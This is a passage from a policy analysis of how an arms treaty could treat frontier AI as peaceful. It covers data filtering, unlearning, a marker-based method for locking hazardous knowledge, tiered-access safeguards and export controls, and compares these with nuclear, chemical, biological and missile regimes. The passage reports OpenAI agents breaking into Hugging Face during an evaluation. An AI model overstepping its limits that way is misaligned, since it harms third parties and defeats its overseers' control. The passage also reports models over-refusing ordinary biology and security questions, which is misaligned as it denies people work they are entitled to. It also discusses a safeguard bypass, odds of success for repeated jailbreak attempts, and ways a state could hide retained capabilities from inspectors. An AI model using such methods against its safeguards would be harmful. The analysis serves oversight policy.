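The method's sevenfold advantage in durability, 92 million tokens against 13 million, is over unlearning. It was little or no more durable than filtering, but it offered a better trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping it. The final model was worse at biology than either filtered model, yet it retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered one. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

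The strict filter shows, on a small scale, how making a model peaceful might make it less useful for drug discovery. Biology is scattered through articles on medicine and chemistry, so a developer who wants to filter it out thoroughly has to discard the subjects that a pharmaceutical company needs most. Even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at these neighbouring subjects, presumably because training on biology improves a model's performance on them. Selective Gradient Masking reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, because they were too small for tests of dangerous ability.

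### Keeping the knowledge and locking it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that dangerous and harmless knowledge are too entangled to separate, so a model should keep both and learn when to withhold what is dangerous. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions that come with the marker and refuse those that don't. The provider never inserts the marker when the public uses the model.

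The main test used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion weights. The general score combines questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Version of the model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Token Inoculation's advantage over RMU looks small here, but it is larger when the model has to write out an answer. A model treated with RMU seldom refuses and often answers wrongly, but its wrong answers can still contain useful details. Other language models judged that 13.8% of the RMU model's answers to hazardous questions contained such details, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model. However, the Token Inoculation model refused 30% of ordinary virology questions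 in this test.

Lee and colleagues also found that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about the hazardous subject. They varied how many answers in the fine-tuning data were correct, and across 24 runs the correlation was moderate (0.54). Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this, since models that had never learned medicine were easier to teach to refuse medical questions. Both findings can be right, because unfamiliarity can help a model refuse a whole field without helping it distinguish topics within that field. For example, Rathi and Radford's filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

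A model with Token Inoculation still contains all its dangerous abilities. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights secret and that the attacker is a customer. A customer who types the marker gains nothing, but the provider can insert it properly and use those abilities whenever it likes. A treaty therefore can't rely on this method to restrain a state that is itself the provider.

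### Evidence at frontier scale

All these models are small by the standards of 2026. The largest one trained from scratch had 6.9 billion weights, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs in that experiment came to $476,000. No published test appears to compare a frontier model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered data, a comparison that would require paying to train two frontier models.

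Frontier developers do some filtering of their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of those who mentioned it gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers found one filtering method ineffective on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, the larger with about 120 billion weights. A better filter might still work. Filtering of this kind is also far from universal. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a filter for personal data and sexual content and leaves the detection of individual harms to future work.

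Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured increased with model size, and Selective Gradient Masking leaked less in larger models. But larger models learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might acquire a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses, which would eventually reverse the trend they found. Nobody has trained filtered models large enough to test this.

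### Facts that come back

Even a perfect filter of training data controls only what the model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave their models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that a model may find through online search what its developer left out of the training data.

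O'Brien and colleagues make the fair reply that if the dangerous text is easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could find it without the model. This argument is strongest for a single fact in a single paper and weaker for a model that can read several hundred papers overnight, identify which of them contradict each other and work out a procedure that none of them gives in full. Filtering would still help with information that is hard to find, but removing published facts becomes less useful as models get better at research.

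A model may also be able to infer things it was never directly taught. In an early, harmless example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, and according to Rathi and Radford it picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in them. *Open Technical Problems* cites later work in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data, but says it is unresolved whether unsafe abilities could arise in practice from data that a filter had approved. A frontier model that knows chemistry and molecular biology thoroughly has most of the pieces it would need. The models in the filtering experiments were too weak to test this, and the 6.9-billion-weight models had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

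### Skills that are not made of facts

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge there consists of particular facts found in a fairly small number of documents. Filtering out toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour, either in other researchers' experiments or in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests on the resulting models. O'Brien and colleagues think it failed because toxic behaviour doesn't depend on exact knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

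Computer security is a hard case by this standard. A developer could remove articles about known attacks, and the model would know less about them. But the problem-solving skills that models used against AISI's simulated networks also come from ordinary programming, and removing all the text and practice that taught them would leave the developer without a good programming model. Lee and colleagues applied Token Inoculation to cybersecurity and found a better balance than with the alternatives, but they measured accuracy on hazardous questions and did not test whether the model could break into anything. The method also leaves the ability in place. None of these methods therefore seems likely to produce a frontier programming model that cannot hack, although nobody has published a serious attempt.

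### What an inspector would need

Suppose a state announces that it has removed knowledge of biological weapons from its best model and invites inspectors to check. Inspectors could not confirm the removal just by asking the model questions. A model with Token Inoculation would refuse hazardous questions, and an inspector who did not know about the marker could not tell from the refusals that the model still had the knowledge.

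A better test is to try to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a model really lacks an ability. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model treated only with unlearning recovered its biology knowledge in 50 steps of retraining, whereas the filtered and masked models took 325 to 350. This suggests that an inspector who knew how fast a model learns the material for the first time could look for one that learned it suspiciously fast.

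To run that test, the inspector would need the weights, or at least supervised access to them, and enough chips to retrain a frontier model. The inspector would also need a collection of dangerous text to retrain it on, which is itself a proliferation risk. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but held back the documents they had filtered out. The states would have to agree beforehand on what belonged in the collection, which means agreeing on where dangerous biology begins. Even then, one failed attempt to restore the knowledge would not prove that another would fail. Training records could add confidence, but they would also reveal much about how the state builds all its other models, and Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse that kind of exposure.

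A greater difficulty is that the state may have another copy of the dangerous model. Selective Gradient Masking produces two models from one training run, a dangerous one before the deletion and a clean one after it. Shilov and colleagues consider this an advantage because trusted researchers could use the full version. In the Wikipedia test, the reserved weights were a thirty-second of one kind of component and a sixty-fourth of another, so a state could delete them in front of the inspectors and keep a copy on a small drive. Filtering offers little more assurance. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train the missing material back in fairly efficiently, though this would be expensive for an outsider.

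Removal therefore works best against people who have only the cleaned weights, such as foreign buyers or anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A treaty could reasonably require removal for models that a state publishes or exports. Removal does least to restrain the developer. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a particular model lacks an ability, but to confirm that the state has no model with that ability, they would have to account for every copy and every large training run.

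## One model, different safeguards for different users

Frontier developers mostly leave dangerous abilities in the model and control who can use them. The weights are usually the same for every customer, but the safeguards differ. A treaty that adopted this practice would treat the model as peaceful while its safeguards were on, and inspectors would check the safeguards instead of the weights.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to the security specialists and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which had given them early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. It also planned to give selected biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cybersecurity safeguards on.

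OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced security features. Other security professionals can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, which has two tiers called Blue and Red. A help page from OpenAI sets out what each tier gets:

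| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

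A customer therefore needs a higher level of trust to get the same freedom with a more capable model.

The weights are not always identical. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* calls a cybersecurity-specific model. This difference hardly helps an inspector, because a developer can cheaply fine-tune the strict version into the permissive one.

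### From sign-up to account closure

The first safeguard is checking who the customer is. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme had three levels when it began in February 2026. Standard users faced automatic monitoring, users who passed an identity check got more help with defensive work, and a third group joined by invitation. Approval covers only the organisation's own work. OpenAI forbids approved customers to share their access with outside users or build it into products for them, since one approved firm could otherwise serve any number of unapproved ones.

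An identity check establishes who someone is and perhaps where they work, but not what they intend. A security firm that tests its clients' networks does the same things as an intruder, but with the clients' permission. The developer therefore relies on the firm's reputation and on the threat of cutting off its access.

Next, a classifier checks what the customer types and what the model produces. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only something harmless. According to *Claude Debuts Another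 Opus*, Claude Opus 5, a later model, has a staged system in which a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious on for a second check.

The system then either refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Most people would rather have a slightly worse answer than none, so Anthropic can flag more requests than it could if it refused each one. The model may also refuse because of its training, without any classifier. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

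A refusal rate of 91.5% gives less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of eight attempts all failing would be 0.915⁸, or about 49%, so an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and there are other safeguards besides refusals. But a developer still has to detect repeated attempts as well as refuse them.

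Developers therefore monitor accounts over time. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can find attacks that span many requests. OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations and applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers risky. As a last resort, a developer can close the account, but the user can open another one unless the identity check recognises them.

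Monitoring also creates a risk for a state that wants to use the model peacefully, because its foreign ministry or drug companies would have to let the developer store their questions for a month. Anthropic promises to log staff access to the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, but that might not reassure a rival government. Vaynman and Volpe identified a similar problem with inspections, except that here the user's secrets are at risk.

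### The cost to legitimate users

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. In an example with invented numbers, a developer receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, so it blocks 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

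In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of blocked requests that are really malicious is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is only 0.00001, so the result depends almost entirely on *f*:

| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious share of blocked requests |
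|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

A second check on the flagged requests helps a good deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would stop about 90 malicious requests and block about 1,000 legitimate ones. In practice, the second check would probably misclassify many of the same requests as the first, so the gain would be smaller.

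The first classifier also misses five malicious requests, and how much that matters depends on what they ask for. Stopping 95% might be a great success when the requests involve stolen passwords, but even one miss might be too many when they involve a virus that could start a pandemic. A developer who wants to catch the last few has to block far more legitimate work.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1% in the example, because a session can contain many requests, and the figure covers all subjects and includes correct flags. But malicious users are presumably rare, so most of the affected sessions were probably legitimate.

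The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked suspicious. If one session in fifty were about biology, Anthropic could divert every one of them and add only two percentage points to the average. A programmer might therefore have found Fable 5 nearly the same as Mythos 5, even though a biologist using it got mostly Opus 4.8.

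The public version of Mythos 5 largely left out drug design, a standard example of what a peaceful-use exemption should protect. Anthropic says its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In another test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic withheld this ability from the public because it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

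Security researchers have similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders partly in response. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. After the model returned from its suspension in July, some users said it would not answer basic biology questions. These complaints don't include measured rates, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

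Tiered access is meant to reduce this burden, because the biology filter no longer applies to biologists who have passed vetting. The burden then falls on legitimate researchers who cannot get approval, such as those at a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no partners. Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with a small number of researchers. A treaty would have to specify who approves users and whether rejected applicants can appeal, or its promise of peaceful use would depend on whom a few companies choose to approve.

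### The June 2026 suspension

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed the same export restriction on both models. On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

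Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the identity check, the first in the chain of safeguards, could not make the distinction the government required. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not tell it to shut them down. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

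The controls lasted 18 days and ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5, with full safeguards | Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic disables it | Commerce requires a licence; Anthropic disables it |
| 26 June | Still under control | Commerce exempts listed partners and their foreign employees |
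| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of American organisations |

No official document from the episode explains why the order covered Fable 5 as well as Mythos 5. The letter named both models and, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, contains a letter in which four members of Congress asked Lutnick what distinguished these models from others, including open-weight ones. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told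 a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but he did not describe the evaluation.

The most likely reason is that officials doubted the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. If users can get past the filters, the public version gives them the same capabilities as the restricted one, so it makes sense to control both. It fits this explanation that the government withdrew the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

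Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Officials may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

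The exemption of 26 June went to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and an annex listed those partners. For four days, foreign employees of some American organisations could use the more dangerous version without a licence, while a foreign student still needed one for Fable 5, the filtered version. Commerce distinguished between the two versions by who would use them, and Fable 5's filters alone were not enough to exempt it.

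The final settlement also treated the two versions alike. Commerce released both and relied on promises from Anthropic. If the safeguards had been the only issue, it could have released Fable 5 after the new classifier was added and kept Mythos 5 under licence. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

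### What the law would have to control

Whether two versions of a model are legally the same depends on what the law controls. If it controls the weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same item, and a customer who types a question doesn't receive that item. If it controls the answers, the versions are different, because one gives far fewer dangerous answers than the other. The June letter controlled "models" without specifying whether that meant the weights or the answers.

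American export law gives little support for treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules cover the "release" of technology, such as handing over source code, and that a user of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but the same rules exempt compiled software even though a determined engineer can recover something like the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that, under advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on the department's website, remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

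The episode is weak evidence about how a treaty would work, because it was one government's emergency measure on doubtful legal authority and negotiators could write a clearer rule. For example, they could exempt a named service with approved safeguards while still controlling the model's weights.

They would then need a standard for how good the safeguards must be. Anthropic complained that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It has begun to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The initial proposal has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models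 could do the same. A treaty body could use a scale like this, but someone would have to assign the scores, and in June the developer and its government disagreed about a single report.

Approval would also have to be continuous. Anthropic replaced the relevant classifier within about two weeks, and both companies say they keep adjusting their safeguards. An inspector who approved Fable 5 on 9 June would have approved a system that no longer existed on 1 July. The American government took more than two weeks to settle the matter even with the developer's cooperation, daily talks with its staff and a testing centre of its own, and a foreign inspectorate could expect less help.

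### Who the safeguards leave free

Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. It aims to make such attempts slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before they succeed. At launch, more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme had produced no universal bypass, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Safeguards like these may work quite well against individuals with little money and skill.

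Like Token Inoculation, these safeguards do not restrain whoever holds the weights, whether the developer or a government that controls the developer, has an agreement with it or steals a copy. While Fable 5 routed most of the public's biology questions to an older model, Anthropic's own scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins. Their work was legitimate, but the safeguards did not ensure that.

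Customer safeguards also don't cover what a model does inside the company. In July 2026, during an evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checks on customers could not have prevented the attack, because no customer had asked for it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI has since added more monitoring of its agents.

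This is the most damaging limit for an agreement between states. Suppose the United States and China agreed that a frontier model with approved safeguards counts as peaceful. Each could offer such a model to the world and run the same weights without safeguards for its armed forces. The two versions would use the same kind of chips, perhaps in the same building, and an outside observer could not tell which was running. From Beijing's point of view, the filters on an American model restrict Chinese customers but not the American government. The list of trusted partners attached to the June letter would not reassure Beijing, since the American government decided who was on it.

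These safeguards don't work for open-weight models, because once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't check identities, run a classifier, monitor traffic or close an account. Given the four-to-six-month lag that AISI found, an ability that a leading developer keeps behind filters in January may be available without them by the summer. Developers can try to lengthen that lag by blocking distillation, as Anthropic does, but they can't stop a competitor from developing the same ability independently.

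A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to repair their software before attackers get similar tools. It helps less in biology, because nobody can fix weaknesses in the human immune system in half a year. A treaty that classified models as peaceful based on their safeguards would therefore also have to restrict publishing the weights of models above some level of ability, and enforce that restriction on developers in every country that could train such a model.

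## Exempting by purpose in chemical, biological, nuclear and missile agreements

Safeguards on a deployed model restrain its customers but not its owner. A treaty could restrain the owner too by exempting models according to their purpose. A government would declare that its frontier models serve, for example, medicine and education, and would break the treaty if it used them for a forbidden purpose. States have already accepted rules of this kind for uranium, toxic chemicals and microbes, all of which have peaceful uses. These rules have worked about as well as inspectors have been able to detect false declarations.

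### Nuclear material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the variety of the element that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage in small steps by spinning uranium gas so that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. Inspectors can measure the percentage in a sample and compare it with what the state declared. The other route to a bomb is reprocessing, in which chemists dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium, which inspectors can also measure.

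Klyman and Piliero overstate the "hard lines" they see in nuclear technology when they call enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing "the two processes unique to bomb-making that have no peaceful purpose". France extracts plutonium from spent fuel and reuses it in power stations, and some research reactors and submarines run on highly enriched uranium. Because the NPT forbids only explosive devices, a member without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for a submarine's reactor.

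Nor does enrichment have a natural stopping point between fuel and bomb. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. If a fraction *x* of some uranium is uranium-235, its value per kilogram is

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The work a plant does is the value of the product and the waste, each multiplied by its mass, minus the value of the uranium that went in. Making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A state that stops along the way has already done most of this work:

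| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Power stations | 74% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 92% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | 98% |

(These shares assume that the last stage returns its leftovers at the natural concentration.) The early steps take the most work because the plant has the most material to process then. It turns about 218 kilograms of natural uranium into 27 kilograms of reactor fuel, and then into 1 kilogram of uranium for a bomb.

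A plant that makes reactor fuel has done about three quarters of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. At 60% enrichment, the level Iran reached in 2021, only about 2% of that work remains. The IAEA's 20% boundary between low and high enrichment is a convention on a continuous scale, but it is useful because other states get some warning when a state crosses it. How much warning they get depends on how many centrifuges that state has and how much enriched uranium it has stored.

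This is still a much better test than anything available for AI, but it has failed several times. Under a basic agreement, inspectors check the materials and sites that a state declares. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, describes in Asterisk how the IAEA discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, but it applies only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. Robichaud adds that a state can be "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon" without breaking any rules.

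*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts reporting violations to the UN Security Council among the IAEA's core powers. An inspector's measurement can therefore lead to Council sanctions, although any permanent member can veto them.

### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies a purpose test to a far larger industry. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

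The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. They also include military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, so an army may store poisonous rocket fuel. The convention also obliges its members to encourage peaceful chemistry, as India's national authority (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions*.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. German troops used the gas as a weapon in 1915, and waterworks worldwide use it to disinfect drinking water. Suppose a waterworks serves 100,000 people who each use 300 litres a day, and adds two milligrams of chlorine to every litre. It would need 60 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 22 tonnes a year.

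Inspectors can identify a chemical and weigh it to check whether its type and quantity fit the declared purpose, even though they cannot observe anyone's intentions. Here the declared purpose is clean water. Chlorine fits that purpose, whereas a tank of the nerve agent sarin would contradict it. A store of five tonnes of chlorine would last about twelve weeks, which is reasonable, but the manager would have to explain a store of 500 tonnes, which would last nearly 23 years.

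Quantity is much weaker evidence at a large plant. A factory that makes 200,000 tonnes of chlorine a year for plastics could divert five tonnes, or 0.0025% of its output, and the loss would probably fall within ordinary measurement error.

Inspectors also can't visit every site in an industry that makes more than 70,000 substances. The convention therefore bases most declarations and routine inspections on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents, such as sarin, and their closest precursors, which have hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with legitimate uses in smaller amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene.

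Chlorine is on none of the schedules, although Vaynman and Volpe place it in Schedule 3. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* cites it as an example of a harmful chemical that is unlisted but still illegal to use as a weapon. The schedules mostly determine where inspectors look. The general purpose criterion determines what is illegal, so a newly invented poison is banned as a weapon even if it is on no list.

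Governments took more than a decade to agree on inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, talks on a total ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987. Governments then argued over how to protect the secrets of chemical companies and of military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. They settled on "managed access", which requires a site to let inspectors in but allows its staff to lock data in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. Companies in many countries were already used to government inspectors, and by then their technology was old enough that a visitor would learn little of commercial value.

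The criterion has failed where a state had an innocent explanation for the chemical. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later attributed chlorine attacks to its air force. Syria also used chlorine to disinfect water, so a cylinder of it in a warehouse would not have been evidence of a weapon, and its purpose became clear only when a helicopter dropped it.

New molecules are a different problem, because the law covers them but inspectors may not know to look for them. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the organisation's scientific advisers, warns that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. It also describes a widely cited experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted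 toxicity. Someone who designs a molecule with AI and has a remote automated laboratory make it may never buy the ingredients or equipment that authorities usually watch for.

### Biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies a similar test to microbes and toxins. A member may keep them only in types and quantities that it can justify for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectors to check whether a member's stocks match its justification.

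Negotiators deliberately left out verification. Vaynman and Volpe explain that effective checks would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

That assumption was wrong. After signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

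Inspections would have helped, but they would have produced less evidence of purpose than in chemistry. The type of microbe seldom shows whether the work is peaceful, because a laboratory needs the dangerous strain to develop a vaccine against it. The convention also permits defensive research, so a government found with anthrax can plausibly say it is for medicine or defence. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, as quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, concludes that the capabilities for making biological weapons are virtually identical to those used in defensive programmes and legitimate civilian work.

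Quantity is also poor evidence of purpose, because microbes multiply. With enough nutrients and tank space, a culture that doubled every hour would grow from one gram to about one tonne in 20 hours. Real production is slower and harder, but a state could still destroy its stock before an inspection and grow more afterwards. Large fermentation tanks and equipment for loading germs into bombs are better evidence, but pharmaceutical companies also have large tanks, and a secret programme can leave the bombs until last.

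Later talks on adding inspections collapsed in the early 2000s. By then suitable equipment had spread almost everywhere, and biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections that might expose their discoveries.

### Rockets

Rocket exporters have mostly given up on judging purpose. A satellite launch rocket needs different guidance and a warhead that survives re-entry to become a long-range missile, but the engines, tanks and staging are much the same. In the early 1960s, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the Soviet military. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers that would have required inspectors at both military and civilian sites, and the Soviet Union refused.

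By the 1970s missiles and space launchers had become easier to tell apart. The superpowers put their missiles in underground silos, while space launchers became larger and continued to take off from well-known sites above ground. The two governments could then limit missiles without inspecting space programmes. The difference arose because missiles, unlike space launchers, had to survive an attack, not because either government designed it for arms control.

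That difference doesn't help an exporter, because a buyer can learn from a space launcher and build the silo later. In 1987 seven countries therefore created the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Vaynman and Volpe classify as an agreement that restrains sellers. Its strictest category covers any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, including space launchers and the sounding rockets that scientists use to study the upper atmosphere. Members have a strong presumption against approving such exports, whatever the buyer says they are for. They also take into account that a rocket can carry more over a shorter distance, so a buyer cannot avoid the limit by promising to carry a light payload.

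The regime's members state in their guidelines that they don't mean to impede national space programmes, provided these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any useful space launcher could contribute, so the exemption is narrow in practice. An exporter may refuse to supply a space agency with only peaceful aims because of what its rocket could do. The regime is also a voluntary arrangement among suppliers, and it does not stop a country from developing a rocket by itself.

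A missile agreement can fail when negotiators leave open whether it covers launches for peaceful purposes. On 29 February 2012 North Korea announced a moratorium on long-range missile launches as part of an understanding with the United States that included food aid. About two weeks later it announced that it would launch a satellite, which it did not count as a missile launch. The United States disagreed, and the understanding collapsed after the rocket took off in April. The Security Council had already avoided this ambiguity in 2009 by demanding that North Korea stop any launch "using ballistic missile technology", a phrase that covers satellite launches.

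### The pattern across technologies

These four cases are among the 29 episodes that Vaynman and Volpe compared. They rated each technology "high" or "low" for how easily an observer can tell its uses apart and for how widely states and businesses use it. They weighed the evidence case by case, without a fixed formula.

| Telling uses apart | Number of uses | Episodes | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
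| Easy | Few | 2 | Both |
| Hard | Few | 6 | Nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none for early long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy | Many | 16 | Most, though victors imposed some on defeated states |
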